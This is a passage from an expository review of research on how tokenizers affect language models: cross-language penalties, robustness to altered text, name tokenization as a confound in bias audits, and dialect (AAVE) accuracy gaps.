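Meister and colleagues tested what happens when a tokenizer's designers ignore a language. They built vocabularies from English alone, from the 6 languages with the most text, from the 21 with the most text, and from all 31 languages. They trained every model on all 31.

Every language did worse when the tokenizer had not learned from it. The average penalty was 0.088 bits per byte for Korean and 0.264 for Chinese, which adds up to 33 extra bits for a Chinese sentence of average length. Moving from the 6-language vocabulary to the 31-language one improved 30 of the 31 scores and changed the English score by less than chance variation.

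The way words are split does not account for all of the penalty. The models with the narrower tokenizers were also trained on less text in each of the 30 languages left out, typically 18% less, and the languages that lost the most text tended to have the largest penalties.

The penalties also tended to be larger for languages with less training text, but the correlation (−0.33) was not statistically significant. The correlation was stronger (−0.63) and significant among the 15 languages that exactly two of the tokenizers left out. However, giving small languages more weight in the tokenizer's training text did not help them, so a larger share is not always better.

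### Fewer pieces or more text

The 54 tokenizers can also be compared within a single language, which avoids many of the problems of comparing languages. On average, tokenizers with higher fertility in a language, meaning more splitting, had worse prediction scores in that language, by about 0.015 bits per byte for each standard deviation of fertility.

To check whether the amount of text explained this, Meister and colleagues compared runs that differed only in the length of training and estimated how much the extra text improved scores. They then subtracted that improvement from the scores, using four estimates of its size. The link between fertility and scores shrank only slightly, to 0.0135 under the strongest correction, and remained significant under all four. The link with bytes per token was significant under only one. Earlier studies that found better results with more efficient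 tokenizers may therefore have partly measured the benefit of training on more text.

The fertility result is some evidence that splitting has an effect of its own, although the tokenizers also differ in other ways. The pattern reversed in Tamil, where tokenizers that used fewer tokens per word tended to have worse scores. The training data contained only 17 megabytes of Tamil, and longer tokens occur less often, so the model may have had too few examples to learn them well. If so, the best amount of splitting for a language depends on how much text in that language the model was trained on, and heavy splitting and scarce training data cannot be treated as fully separate explanations for poor results.

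### Fourteen ready-made tokenizers

In *TokSuite* (2026, first released in December 2025), Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues looked at what happens when text is less tidy than the clean, edited sentences used to measure bits per byte. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters, each with a different existing tokenizer. The models shared the same design, data source and number of training tokens, about 100 billion. They also started with the same initial values for any token their vocabularies had in common.

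The training text was 40% English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. For the main test, the team wrote 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as naming the capital of France, and native speakers translated them. The speakers then altered the questions as real users might. They typed Turkish on an English keyboard, for instance, which turns *ş* into *s*, or added the optional vowel marks to Farsi. Other tests used mathematics, scientific notation and decorative characters. The score is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

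loss = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) ÷ accuracy on original questions

The smallest average loss belonged to the model with TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 entries built only from English text. These are seven of the 14:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary entries | Tokens per Farsi word | Training text read (GB) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 7.74 | 216 | 17% |
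| XGLM | 256,008 | 1.36 | 477 | 22% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 7.72 | 100 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 1.93 | 467 | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 4.91 | 264 | 25% |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 1.83 | 471 | 26% |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 130,000 | 1.92 | 437 | 27% |

Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that TokenMonster does well because it splits the same word more consistently. Many tokenizers have one token for *hello* at the start of a text and another for *hello* after a space, while TokenMonster treats them alike. It also looks ahead before deciding where to split. They did not test this explanation separately. Small pieces alone don't explain the result, because the byte tokenizer splits Farsi just as finely and lost more accuracy.

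A small loss is also easier to achieve from a lower starting score. On the original questions, TokenMonster's model scored 68% in Turkish and 85% in Italian, compared with 82% and 98% for Gemma 2's. Averaged over the five languages, the scores were 78% and 86%. Losing 17% and 26% of those scores would bring both models to about 64%. The English-only tokenizer made its model less sensitive to altered text, but not clearly better at answering altered questions.

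Even so, fertility did not significantly predict the losses, which counts against a simple link between the number of pieces and a model's ability to cope with messy text. The amount of training text did not seem to matter either, since the average loss was still 24% when the team retrained four of the models on identical text. How much the tokens change when the spelling changes may matter more. If the space in the Turkish *gün sayısı* ("number of days") comes one letter too late, Llama's tokenizer cuts the resulting *güns ayısı* into *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*, leaving neither original word intact. A byte tokenizer produces nearly the same sequence as it does for the correct spelling. The 14 models lost an average of 15% of their accuracy to errors of this general kind in English and 21% in the other languages.

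### A Spanish tokenizer for a Spanish model

Spanish has far more training text than Tamil, and ordinary tokenizers split it only moderately, so it is a test of whether even mild splitting matters. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained one model on English and another on Spanish, each with a billion parameters and 60 billion tokens of text. Both models used Llama's tokenizer at first. The researchers then gave the Spanish model a tokenizer built only from Spanish.

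On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the Spanish score rose from 52.7% to 56.6%, closing most of the gap with the English model's 57.7%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the Spanish score rose only from 53.3% to 55.8%, still far below the English model's 67.6%.

The 1.1-point gap on HellaSwag makes the Spanish tokenizer look slightly better than it is, because the English model was still using Llama's. With a tokenizer built only from English, the English model reached 58.9%, and the gap was 2.3 points. The new Spanish tokenizer averaged about 5.1 characters per token, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 for Llama's on Spanish and similar languages. The same 60 billion tokens therefore contained at least a third more Spanish text, which could account for some of the improvement.

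The results on the two tests probably differ because the tests measure different things. The English training text came from a collection selected for educational content, which is more likely to cover school science. Janeiro and colleagues later used an AI model to translate that collection into Spanish and trained a new Spanish model on the translation. The table shows the ARC-Easy scores at each stage.

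| Setup | English | Spanish | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's tokenizer, different training texts | 67.6% | 53.3% | 14.3 |
| Each language has its own tokenizer | 66.8% | 55.8% | 11.0 |
| Spanish text is a translation of the English | 66.6% | 60.7% | 5.9 |
| "Question" and "Answer" labels also in Spanish | 66.6% | 62.8% | 3.8 |

On ARC-Easy, matching the content of the training text narrowed the gap more than matching the tokenizers did. The new text had no similar effect on HellaSwag, where the Spanish model scored 56.3%. Much of the remaining gap on ARC-Easy seems to come from the test itself. The gap was only 0.3 points with five worked examples, a different scoring rule and credit for the model's preferred wording of each answer.

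The gains in French and Portuguese did not closely follow the Spanish pattern. A French tokenizer raised the French model's scores by 2.4 points on HellaSwag and 0.6 on ARC-Easy, while the Portuguese model gained 1.9 points on HellaSwag and 6.8 on ARC-Easy. The Portuguese model's original ARC-Easy score looks odd, however, because a model trained only on Spanish had scored higher on the Portuguese version of the test. All three languages gained on both tests, but the size of the gain on any one test is hard to predict.

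### Words on either side of the limit

Changing a whole tokenizer alters thousands of tokens at once. Lesci and colleagues instead estimate the effect of a single vocabulary entry by comparing words just inside the vocabulary with words just outside it, using a method from economics called regression discontinuity.

The team first let BPE run past its limit of 32,000 merges to find out which entries would have come next. They trained a model with the normal vocabulary and recorded the average log-probability it gave to the characters of each entry, whether those characters formed one token or two. Using about 5,000 entries around the limit, they fitted the formula

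log-probability = smooth trend in merge order + ψ × (1 if the entry is in the vocabulary, 0 if not)

The smooth trend accounts for later entries being gradually rarer. The jump at the limit, ψ, is the estimated effect of having a token. In the smallest model, with 57 million parameters, the log-probability was −7.72 for entries just inside the limit and −10.60 for entries just outside, which gives the 17-fold difference in probability mentioned earlier.

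The method assumes that nothing else about the words changes suddenly at the limit. This is plausible, because the limit is a round number that developers choose without looking at the words near it. The estimate was stable with at least 1,000 entries on each side of the limit. WordPiece gave a similar jump of 2.51 nats.

Part of the effect exists before training. An untrained model assigns equal probability to all 32,000 tokens, so the loss on each token is ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats, and a word split into two tokens has twice the loss of a word kept as one. Most of this difference disappeared in the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps, but the gap then slowly widened again.

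A 17-fold effect on a word is compatible with much smaller changes in average bits per byte, because entries near the 32,000th merge are rare and predicting them better hardly changes the average over a whole text. In a heavily split language, more of the common words lack their own tokens, so the losses could add up, although the loss for each common word might be smaller. The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the limit falls among more frequent words, perhaps because the model has more practice at assembling them from pieces. The experiment covered only English, so it cannot show which influence is stronger in Tamil or Amharic.

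### From small models to frontier models

All these models are very small by current standards. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 1,600 times as many as each model in the 54-tokenizer comparison. Training dozens of models at that scale would be too expensive for most researchers, so they have to judge from smaller ones whether the effects would shrink or persist.

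The jump that Lesci and colleagues measured shrank between 57 million and 340 million parameters but changed little from there to 850 million. It also grew with training. A frontier model is both larger and trained for longer, so we can't tell from these results whether its jump would be larger or smaller.

Altıntaş and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes, but only with Llama's tokenizer. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 78% at 300 million parameters to 93% at 7 billion. The average loss on altered questions was 26% at both 300 million and 1 billion, then 22% at 7 billion, and most of that improvement was on typing errors and similar noise. Increasing model size therefore improved accuracy on the original questions much more than it reduced the loss on altered ones, at least up to 7 billion parameters.

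Meister and colleagues found that the overall ranking of tokenizers was fairly stable. When they trained 11 models for about twice as long, the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.94. Rankings from models with 220 million to 600 million parameters also matched those from the full-sized models for 83% to 88% of tokenizer pairs. This suggests that small models are useful for choosing a tokenizer, although it does not show how much the choice would matter in a large model.

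Tokenizer rankings for individual languages are less dependable. The models in the main comparison read some of their training text two or three times. When the team trained 11 models without repeating any text, the average ranking hardly changed, but the old and new rankings for Chinese were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.11). Frontier developers have more text and may repeat less of it, so a tokenizer that suits a language in a small experiment may not suit it in their models.

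Small models also cannot do many of the tasks that users care about. In the 54-tokenizer comparison, accuracy on a multilingual reading test stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Higher fertility predicted slightly lower scores on a grammar test and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but scores on the latter stayed close to chance in several languages. Such models also would not show any effect on long reasoning, which helped DeepSeek R1 so much in African languages.

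Another limit is that the 31 languages include Tamil and Bengali but none of the most heavily split ones, such as Santali, Odia and Amharic. A better vocabulary could make a larger difference in those languages, or there could be too little training text for the model to benefit from it.

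## Names that get one token and names that are split

First names can help separate the effects of splitting from those of scarce data, because a tokenizer may keep one name whole and split another that is about equally common. First names also matter because researchers use them to test whether models treat people fairly.

In a 2004 labor economics study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Résumés with White-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model by changing the name in a prompt and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, researchers usually conclude that the model is reacting to the race or gender the name suggests.

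That conclusion assumes that the names are otherwise alike. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of *Emily* and *Emilee*, two spellings of one name. A tokenizer may have an entry for *Emily* but split *Emilee* into *Emi* and *lee*, so the model has learned one set of numbers for *Emily* and has to combine two for *Emilee*. *Emily* is also far more common, so it appears more often in the training data. If the model treats the two differently, the cause could be the splitting, the difference in frequency, or something the spelling suggests about the person.

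Models can also associate a name with a famous person. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found that models continued "Donald is a" very differently from the same phrase with other names, apparently because of Donald Trump.

### Early evidence on rare names

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, examined 3,757 American first names in four language models. The median White male name occurred 28,455 times in Wikipedia, compared with 1,566 times for the median Black female name. The tokenizer of Google's BERT kept 61.9% of the White male names as single tokens, but only 8.1% of the Black female names.

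They then measured whether each name's representation inside the model was closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. In BERT, the rarer names of minority groups were closer to the unpleasant words, with a rank correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. The correlation was about zero in GPT-2, and it also disappeared in BERT when they used 8 pleasant and unpleasant words instead of 25.

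Wolfe and Caliskan also argued that models overfit rare names, relying too much on the few contexts in which each name appeared in training. Part of their evidence was a correlation between a name's frequency and how much its representation changes between layers. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) reported a programming error in the measure of this change. After correction, the correlation was no longer significant. The error did not affect their other evidence, that representations of rare names vary less from one sentence to another.

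Since tokenizers tend to split rare names, these results don't separate the effect of splitting from the effects of rarity or race. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) grouped 686 names by race, gender and number of tokens. A BERT model answered multiple-choice questions about social situations in which the right answer did not depend on the name. The study measured how often the model chose a wrong answer when that answer contained a given word. For *Nichelle*, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457, or 3.4%. The rates for 736 words formed each name's profile.

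In almost all comparisons between two groups, a name's profile correctly predicted its group nearly every time, compared with about half the time by chance. Single-token Black female names differed in profile from single-token White female names, so race, or something related to it, mattered even when the number of tokens was the same. Black female names with one token also differed from those with three, so the number of tokens, or something related to it, mattered within a group.

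The pattern was weaker in GPT-2 and in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Some groups' names were also more common than others', which may partly explain the difference between one-token and three-token names. Different profiles do not mean that the model treated one group worse.

### Who gets a single token

In a much larger study, Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, through the eight different tokenizers used by 12 models. Only 23,095 names (4.6%) were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 (0.8%) were in all of them. The number of single-token names ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 20,020 for Aya Expanse, a multilingual model.

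These counts are generous because they include a name if any of eight versions of it, with different capitalization and spacing, was one token. In running text, a name usually follows a space and starts with a capital letter. GPT-5's tokenizer has single tokens for only 6,769 names in that form, compared with 13,575 in any of the eight. For DeepSeek the figure is zero, which is hard to believe for such a large vocabulary and suggests that the software mishandled spaces. If so, the total of 4,052 is also too low, because it includes only names that are single tokens for DeepSeek.

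To compare groups, Nayeem and Rafiei used 7,469 fairly common names that the register links strongly to one gender and one racial or ethnic group.

| Names associated with | Names | One token in at least one tokenizer | One token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
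| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

Differences remained after controlling for the frequency and length of the names. The odds that a Black-associated name was a single token in at least one tokenizer were 0.42 times those of a White-associated name. So if a White-associated name had a 50% chance, a Black-associated name of the same gender, length and frequency would have about a 30% chance. The odds for male-associated names were 3.36 times those for female-associated names.

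Frequency here means the number of people with the name, not how often it appears in text. BPE has no information about race or gender, so the remaining differences probably come from which names people write about, from spelling, and from names such as *Mark* that are also ordinary words. Wolfe and Caliskan's counts fit this explanation, since male names were more common than female ones in most of the training text they examined.

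### Two hundred matched pairs

Nayeem and Rafiei then looked for traces of the splitting inside models. They formed 200 pairs of names, 25 from each group in the table. One name in each pair is a single token in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, while the other takes two or three tokens in all three models. The two names are similar in frequency, length and strength of association with their group in the register. Nayeem and Rafiei used half the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to test it.

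Each name went into a prompt about a fellowship applicant, a job applicant, a patient or someone seeking a loan. Both names in a pair got the same description, and the prompt ended by asking for one adjective to complete "[name] seems". Nayeem and Rafiei did not use the model's answer. They took its internal state at a layer partway through and converted it into probabilities for a short list of adjectives. The score is

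score = Σ (probability of the adjective × weight of the adjective)

The weights run from −5 to 5 and come from SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates how positive or negative words are. For patients the signs are reversed, so a higher score means more concern. For example, *worried* counts as +4.06 and *healthy* as −2.88.

The calculation below, for a fellowship applicant, uses the real weights but invented probabilities, with a probability of zero for the other four adjectives on the list.

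| Adjective | Weight | Single-token name | Split name |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 5.00 | 30% | 28% |
| competent | 2.92 | 40% | 40% |
| promising | 0.94 | 20% | 21% |
| lacking | −3.13 | 10% | 11% |
| **Score** | | **2.54** | **2.42** |

The first score is 0.30 × 5.00 + 0.40 × 2.92 + 0.20 × 0.94 − 0.10 × 3.13 = 2.54. The gap between the names is 0.12, close to the average of 0.131 that Nayeem and Rafiei found for fellowships. Moving two percentage points of probability away from *excellent* can therefore produce a gap of that size.

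The weights are crude, since *competent* has a higher weight than *outstanding* (2.03). But even without the weights, the average gaps were positive on all four tasks, so their direction does not depend on the dictionary.

The next table gives the measured gaps. A positive number means the single-token name scored higher. The last column applies the same score to the model's final output instead of the intermediate layer.

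| Task | Average of three models | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 3B | Average at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (promise) | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | −0.027 |
| Hiring (competence) | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | −0.100 |
| Patient (concern) | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.213 |
| Loan (trustworthiness) | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.081 |

Inside the models, the average gap is positive on every task and within each of the eight groups of names. It tends to be largest for Black-associated names. For fellowships, it is 0.179 for Black-associated names and 0.111 for White-associated names. But Qwen accounts for more than 90% of each overall average. Llama's gaps are small, and Ministral's are close to zero.

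A test of eight models gave mixed results, with positive gaps in 23 of 32 combinations of model and task. The results also depended heavily on the choice of layer. Nayeem and Rafiei read Qwen at layer 30 this time, instead of layer 18, and allowed only adjectives that were single tokens in all eight models. The gap for patients rose from 0.170 to 0.984, while the gap for loans fell from 0.154 to −0.070, which is not distinguishable from zero.

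Further training can also change the gaps, even though the tokenizer stays the same. The gap for patients was 1.539 before Qwen's developers trained the model to follow instructions and −0.056 afterwards.

### What the pairs leave open

Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text. Two names that each belong to 500 people in Florida may appear online at very different rates, and the one that appears more often is more likely to have its own token. The models' greater familiarity with some names could therefore produce the gaps even if splitting had no effect, and the same is true in comparisons between languages.

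The gaps inside the models also do not carry over to the output, where the average gap for fellowships is indistinguishable from zero and the gaps for hiring and patients reverse. In the eight-model test, the split names scored significantly higher for hiring at the output in seven models. Using the intermediate scores to predict which applicant a model would describe as more competent would usually have given the wrong answer.

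Nayeem and Rafiei also tested whether the internal differences can affect decisions. They asked models to choose between two people with identical files. As each model processed the names, they shifted its representation of one name toward adjectives such as *competent* and the other away from them, then reversed the shifts and compared the choices. The choices moved in the expected direction for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama and for 195 in Ministral.

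This shows that changing a name's representation along the measured direction can shift a model's choice, but not that splitting a name does so. The researchers made the change themselves and chose its strength. A more direct test would use the method that Lesci and colleagues applied to ordinary words, and compare names that barely made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with names that barely missed it. Those names should be about equally common in the text used to train the tokenizer.

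### Names in decisions

The available studies of model choices show little sign that models choose split names less often. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models 300,000 times which of two first names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a 20th high school reunion. The models tended to prefer female names, names more typical of the 1980s and more popular names. The number of tokens in a name made no visible difference to their choices.

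This is weak evidence that token count has no effect. The task is artificial, and Bhetwal and colleagues judged the effect of token count from a graph and left token count out of their statistical model. They also drew the names from the 500 most popular for each decade and gender, so few of them may have been split into many tokens.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on more realistic decisions. The models judged job applications, loan applications and emergency patients that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applicants with Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was also not significant after correction.

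Vohra and Ravikiran did not count tokens, but their results offer indirect evidence on whether models penalize split names. Tokenizers split Black-associated names more often, so a large penalty should have lowered those applicants' scores. However, the study used only 40 names and could easily have missed a small penalty. The names were also chosen to be recognizable, so tokenizers may split few of them into many pieces.

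Other studies do find differences by gender. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial and ethnic groups. The models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Male names are more often single tokens, and Keita and colleagues say token length can affect such comparisons. But the versions also differed in pronouns, titles and descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic", so it is unclear how much, if at all, splitting names contributed to the salary gap.

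Names may also affect a decision indirectly. According to *Bias in the Tails* (2026), they subtly change how models summarize a résumé, which makes hiring judgments based on the summary less stable.

### Names in other languages

Models make more mistakes with some non-English names, but not always because the names are split. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested how well models pick out names in Arabic text. Llama 3.3 70B found 63.4% of Arab women's first names and 77.4% of Western ones. In English versions of the same texts, it found more than 99% of both.

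The study looked mainly at place names to find the reasons. Many Arab place names are also ordinary words, while Western names written in Arabic letters rarely have another meaning. Models did worst on Arab place names that were a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word, and did better on names split into several tokens. A single token can be a disadvantage because the model learns one set of numbers for both the place and the word.

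*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found a similar problem in English, where models very often missed people's names that resemble those of minerals, bacteria or syndromes. Models can miss such a name whether it is one token or several.

Unfamiliar names have a smaller effect when the task does not depend on them. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the names of people and things in math problems in several languages. Average accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 4.7 for DeepSeek V3, much less than when the numbers changed. These results suggest a limit on how much splitting names harms accuracy in such tasks, but they do not measure that harm because the averages do not separate whole names from split ones.

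### Checking names before an audit

Even if splitting has only a small effect on decisions, it can distort an audit that is looking for small differences between groups. Suppose a model gives every applicant with a single-token name 4.0 points and every applicant with a split name 3.8, regardless of race. If 60% of the White-associated names and 10% of the Black-associated names are single tokens, the averages are

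White-associated: 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.4 × 3.8 = 3.92
Black-associated: 0.1 × 4.0 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.82

The audit would find a racial gap of 0.10 points. The gap would fall to zero if the audit compared single-token names only with each other and split names only with each other.

Comparing names with similar token counts helps explain the gap, but the gap is still harmful because applicants with Black-associated names would get lower scores on average, whatever the reason. An and Rudinger point out that tracing unequal treatment to the tokenizer might suggest a technical fix but would not in itself resolve the unfairness. An audit should therefore report both the overall gap and the gap among names with similar token counts.

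Nayeem and Rafiei recommend running every name through the tokenizer of the model being tested, since a name can be one token in one model and several in another. Auditors should use the same capitalization and spacing as in the prompt. They can then balance the groups by token count or report results separately for whole and split names. Matching names on how often they occur in text, not just in a population register, would help rule out familiarity as an explanation for differences between groups.

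Using only single-token names is simpler but leaves a very unrepresentative sample. Of the 879 names associated with Black women in the comparison above, only about 12 are single tokens in all 12 tokenizers. A large, varied pool of names is safer. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group, so a few unusual names could not determine the result.

Other choices in an audit's design can matter as much as the names. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate on a list gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least as large as any demographic one they measured. Auditors should therefore vary both the order and the kind of question. They can test how small a bias their method can detect by adding a known bias to the data and checking whether they recover it. When candidates had identical files, models asked about the purpose of the test described it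 as a check for fairness or bias 89% of the time. Giving the candidates different qualifications, balanced across groups, makes the purpose less obvious. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that an audit's conclusion can change with the demographic cue, so results based only on names should not be assumed to hold for dialect or explicit statements of race.

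## Dialects and nonstandard spelling

Dialects of one language make a cleaner test of how token splitting affects models than separate languages do. Standard American English (SAE) and African American Vernacular English (AAVE) use the same alphabet, so a letter takes the same number of bytes in both. They also share most of their words, and someone who speaks both can write the same question in each. However, the comparison doesn't control for familiarity, because models have probably seen much less AAVE than SAE in training.

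### How many tokens a dialect adds

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) includes "I ain't doing all that" as an example of AAVE. GPT-2's tokenizer splits this sentence into the same number of tokens as a version in Standard American English.

| Sentence | GPT-2 tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| I'm not doing all that. | I, 'm, not, doing, all, that, . | 7 |
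| I ain't doing all that. | I, ain, 't, doing, all, that, . | 7 |

Spelling can affect the token count more than grammar does. Writing *doin'* for *doing* adds at least one token, because GPT-2's pre-tokenization rules put the apostrophe in a separate chunk. Grammar can raise or lower the count. The AAVE phrase *more happier* has one more word than the SAE *happier*, but AAVE speakers often leave out *is* and *are*, which removes a token each time.

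On average, text in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) takes slightly more tokens than the same content in Standard American English (SAE). Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, ran seven tokenizers on AAVE tweets and on people's rewrites of them in SAE. The AAVE versions took 0.07 more tokens per word, or about one extra token every 14 words. That is an increase of about 6% over the 1.23 tokens per English word that Ovcharov measured.

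Yang also used MultiVALUE, a program that uses rules to convert standard English into other dialects. The table lists five of these dialects, starting with the one that took the most tokens. The last column compares how well language models predicted each version, measured by perplexity per token (lower is better).

| Dialect | Tokens compared with SAE | Perplexity compared with SAE |
|---|---|---|
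| Appalachian English | More | 2.1 times |
| AAVE | More | 3.1 times |
| Chicano English | More | 1.5 times |
| Indian English | Fewer | 4.0 times |
| Singaporean English | Fewer | 4.9 times |

The models were worst at predicting Indian and Singaporean English, although both took fewer tokens than SAE. If splitting were the main source of difficulty, we would expect the opposite. The result fits the view that unfamiliar text is hard to predict however it is tokenized. The rules may exaggerate the effect by producing sentences that no speaker would use. Perplexity per token can also rise when a dialect drops short, predictable words such as *the*.

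The five dialects ranked in the same order by token count under all seven tokenizers. Yang takes this as a sign that the bias is built into the text and doesn't come from any one algorithm. But the order was similar for a plain word count, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so much of it may come from how many words the rules add or remove. Yang also points out that the order loosely follows the incomes of the groups who speak each dialect. This could easily be a coincidence, because there are only six groups and their incomes are estimated from broad ethnic and regional averages.

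### Weaker reasoning on the same questions

Models answer questions less accurately in AAVE, and the gap is larger than one would expect from the token counts. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other people then checked that the rewrites kept all the essential information. The models of the time averaged 59.7% accuracy on the standard versions and 52.9% on the AAVE ones.

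Yang corrected errors in these questions, turned them into multiple-choice form and gave them to eight newer models. These are the results for five of those models when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | SAE | AAVE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
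| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |

All eight models did worse on AAVE, with or without step-by-step reasoning, although a few single-subject scores were higher on AAVE. The average gap was 3.4 points, which looks smaller than the 2024 gap, but changes to the questions make the two hard to compare.

Prompting a model to reason step by step can narrow the accuracy gap between dialects even when the tokenizer stays the same. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o planning questions directly, its accuracy was 78.3% in Standard American English and 31.2% in African American Vernacular English. When they asked it to reason step by step, the scores were 76.2% and 66.2%.

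The number of pieces also seems to matter less than what the speakers changed. Yang altered the SAE questions with random noise, such as alternating capital and small letters, which breaks up almost every word. Noise and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 1.23 points, compared with 3.09 for AAVE. Lin and colleagues found that inserting AAVE features by rule caused a smaller drop than speakers' own rewrites. They attribute the difference to conversational habits that the rules miss. Some of the rewrites may also be less explicit than the originals, despite the checks.

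### Feeding in the text letter by letter

The main experiment in *The Dialect Tax* is meant to remove the tokenizer's effect from the comparison. A model's vocabulary includes single letters as well as longer pieces, so a researcher can bypass the usual merges and feed in *building* as eight one-letter tokens. *Buildin'* then also becomes eight tokens, and neither spelling benefits from having its own token. Yang reasoned that the accuracy gap should then close if it came from the tokenizer and remain if it came from the model.

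Yang tried this on nine models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The accuracy gap between SAE and AAVE widened in five and narrowed in four, about what chance would produce. The models were also less certain of what would come next in the AAVE version in 93% of pairs, both with ordinary tokens and with letters. Yang is inconsistent about whether letters narrow this difference in certainty.

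The result is good evidence that the extra token splits in a question do not cause most of the accuracy gap. It is much weaker evidence about the tokenizer's role in training. If a model always saw *doin'* in pieces during training and learned its meaning poorly as a result, that weakness would be in the model's weights, and spelling the word out in letters later would not repair it. The *Word Recovery* experiment also showed that models given single letters rebuild whole words and rely on them, and the models learned those words from ordinary tokens. Yang acknowledges that a study that trains no models cannot identify when in training the gap arises.

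Presenting text as single letters can also lower a model's performance. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose method Yang followed, measured this effect on 20 English tests. Qwen2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%. Ghosh and Jyothi found that accuracy generally fell in many languages as they split text into smaller pieces.

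Such losses can change the gap by themselves. If a model loses a fifth of its accuracy on both versions, scores of 60% and 55% become 48% and 44%. The gap narrows from 5 points to 4, even though the model treats dialect no differently than before.

Models also seem to treat text split into letters as misspelled. When Zheng and colleagues gave such text to models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the models replied with misspellings such as "haviin". Splitting SAE into letters may therefore make it look nonstandard too, rather than lead models to treat both dialects equally.

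### Gradients and reward models

Yang looked to training for the source of the gap by comparing gradients, which describe how training on a text would adjust a model's weights. Two texts have similar gradients if they would adjust the weights in similar directions. Across nine models, the gradients for the AAVE and SAE versions of a question were less similar than those for two unrelated SAE questions, even though the two versions had the same meaning.

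| Text compared with an SAE question | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE question | 0.57 |
| The same question with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same question with 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| The same question in AAVE | 0.35 |
| The same question in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Yang concludes that dialect is harder for models to learn from. The models predicted AAVE worse, by about 0.56 nats per token, which makes the correct token a little over half as probable. But the gradient similarity scores may mostly reflect how many tokens two texts share. Alternating capitals had the lowest score, yet accuracy under this kind of noise fell by at most 1.23 points, so dissimilar gradients do not necessarily lead to worse answers. Yang also measured the scores in models already trained on ordinary tokens, so they can't separate the tokenizer's effect from that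 of scarce data.

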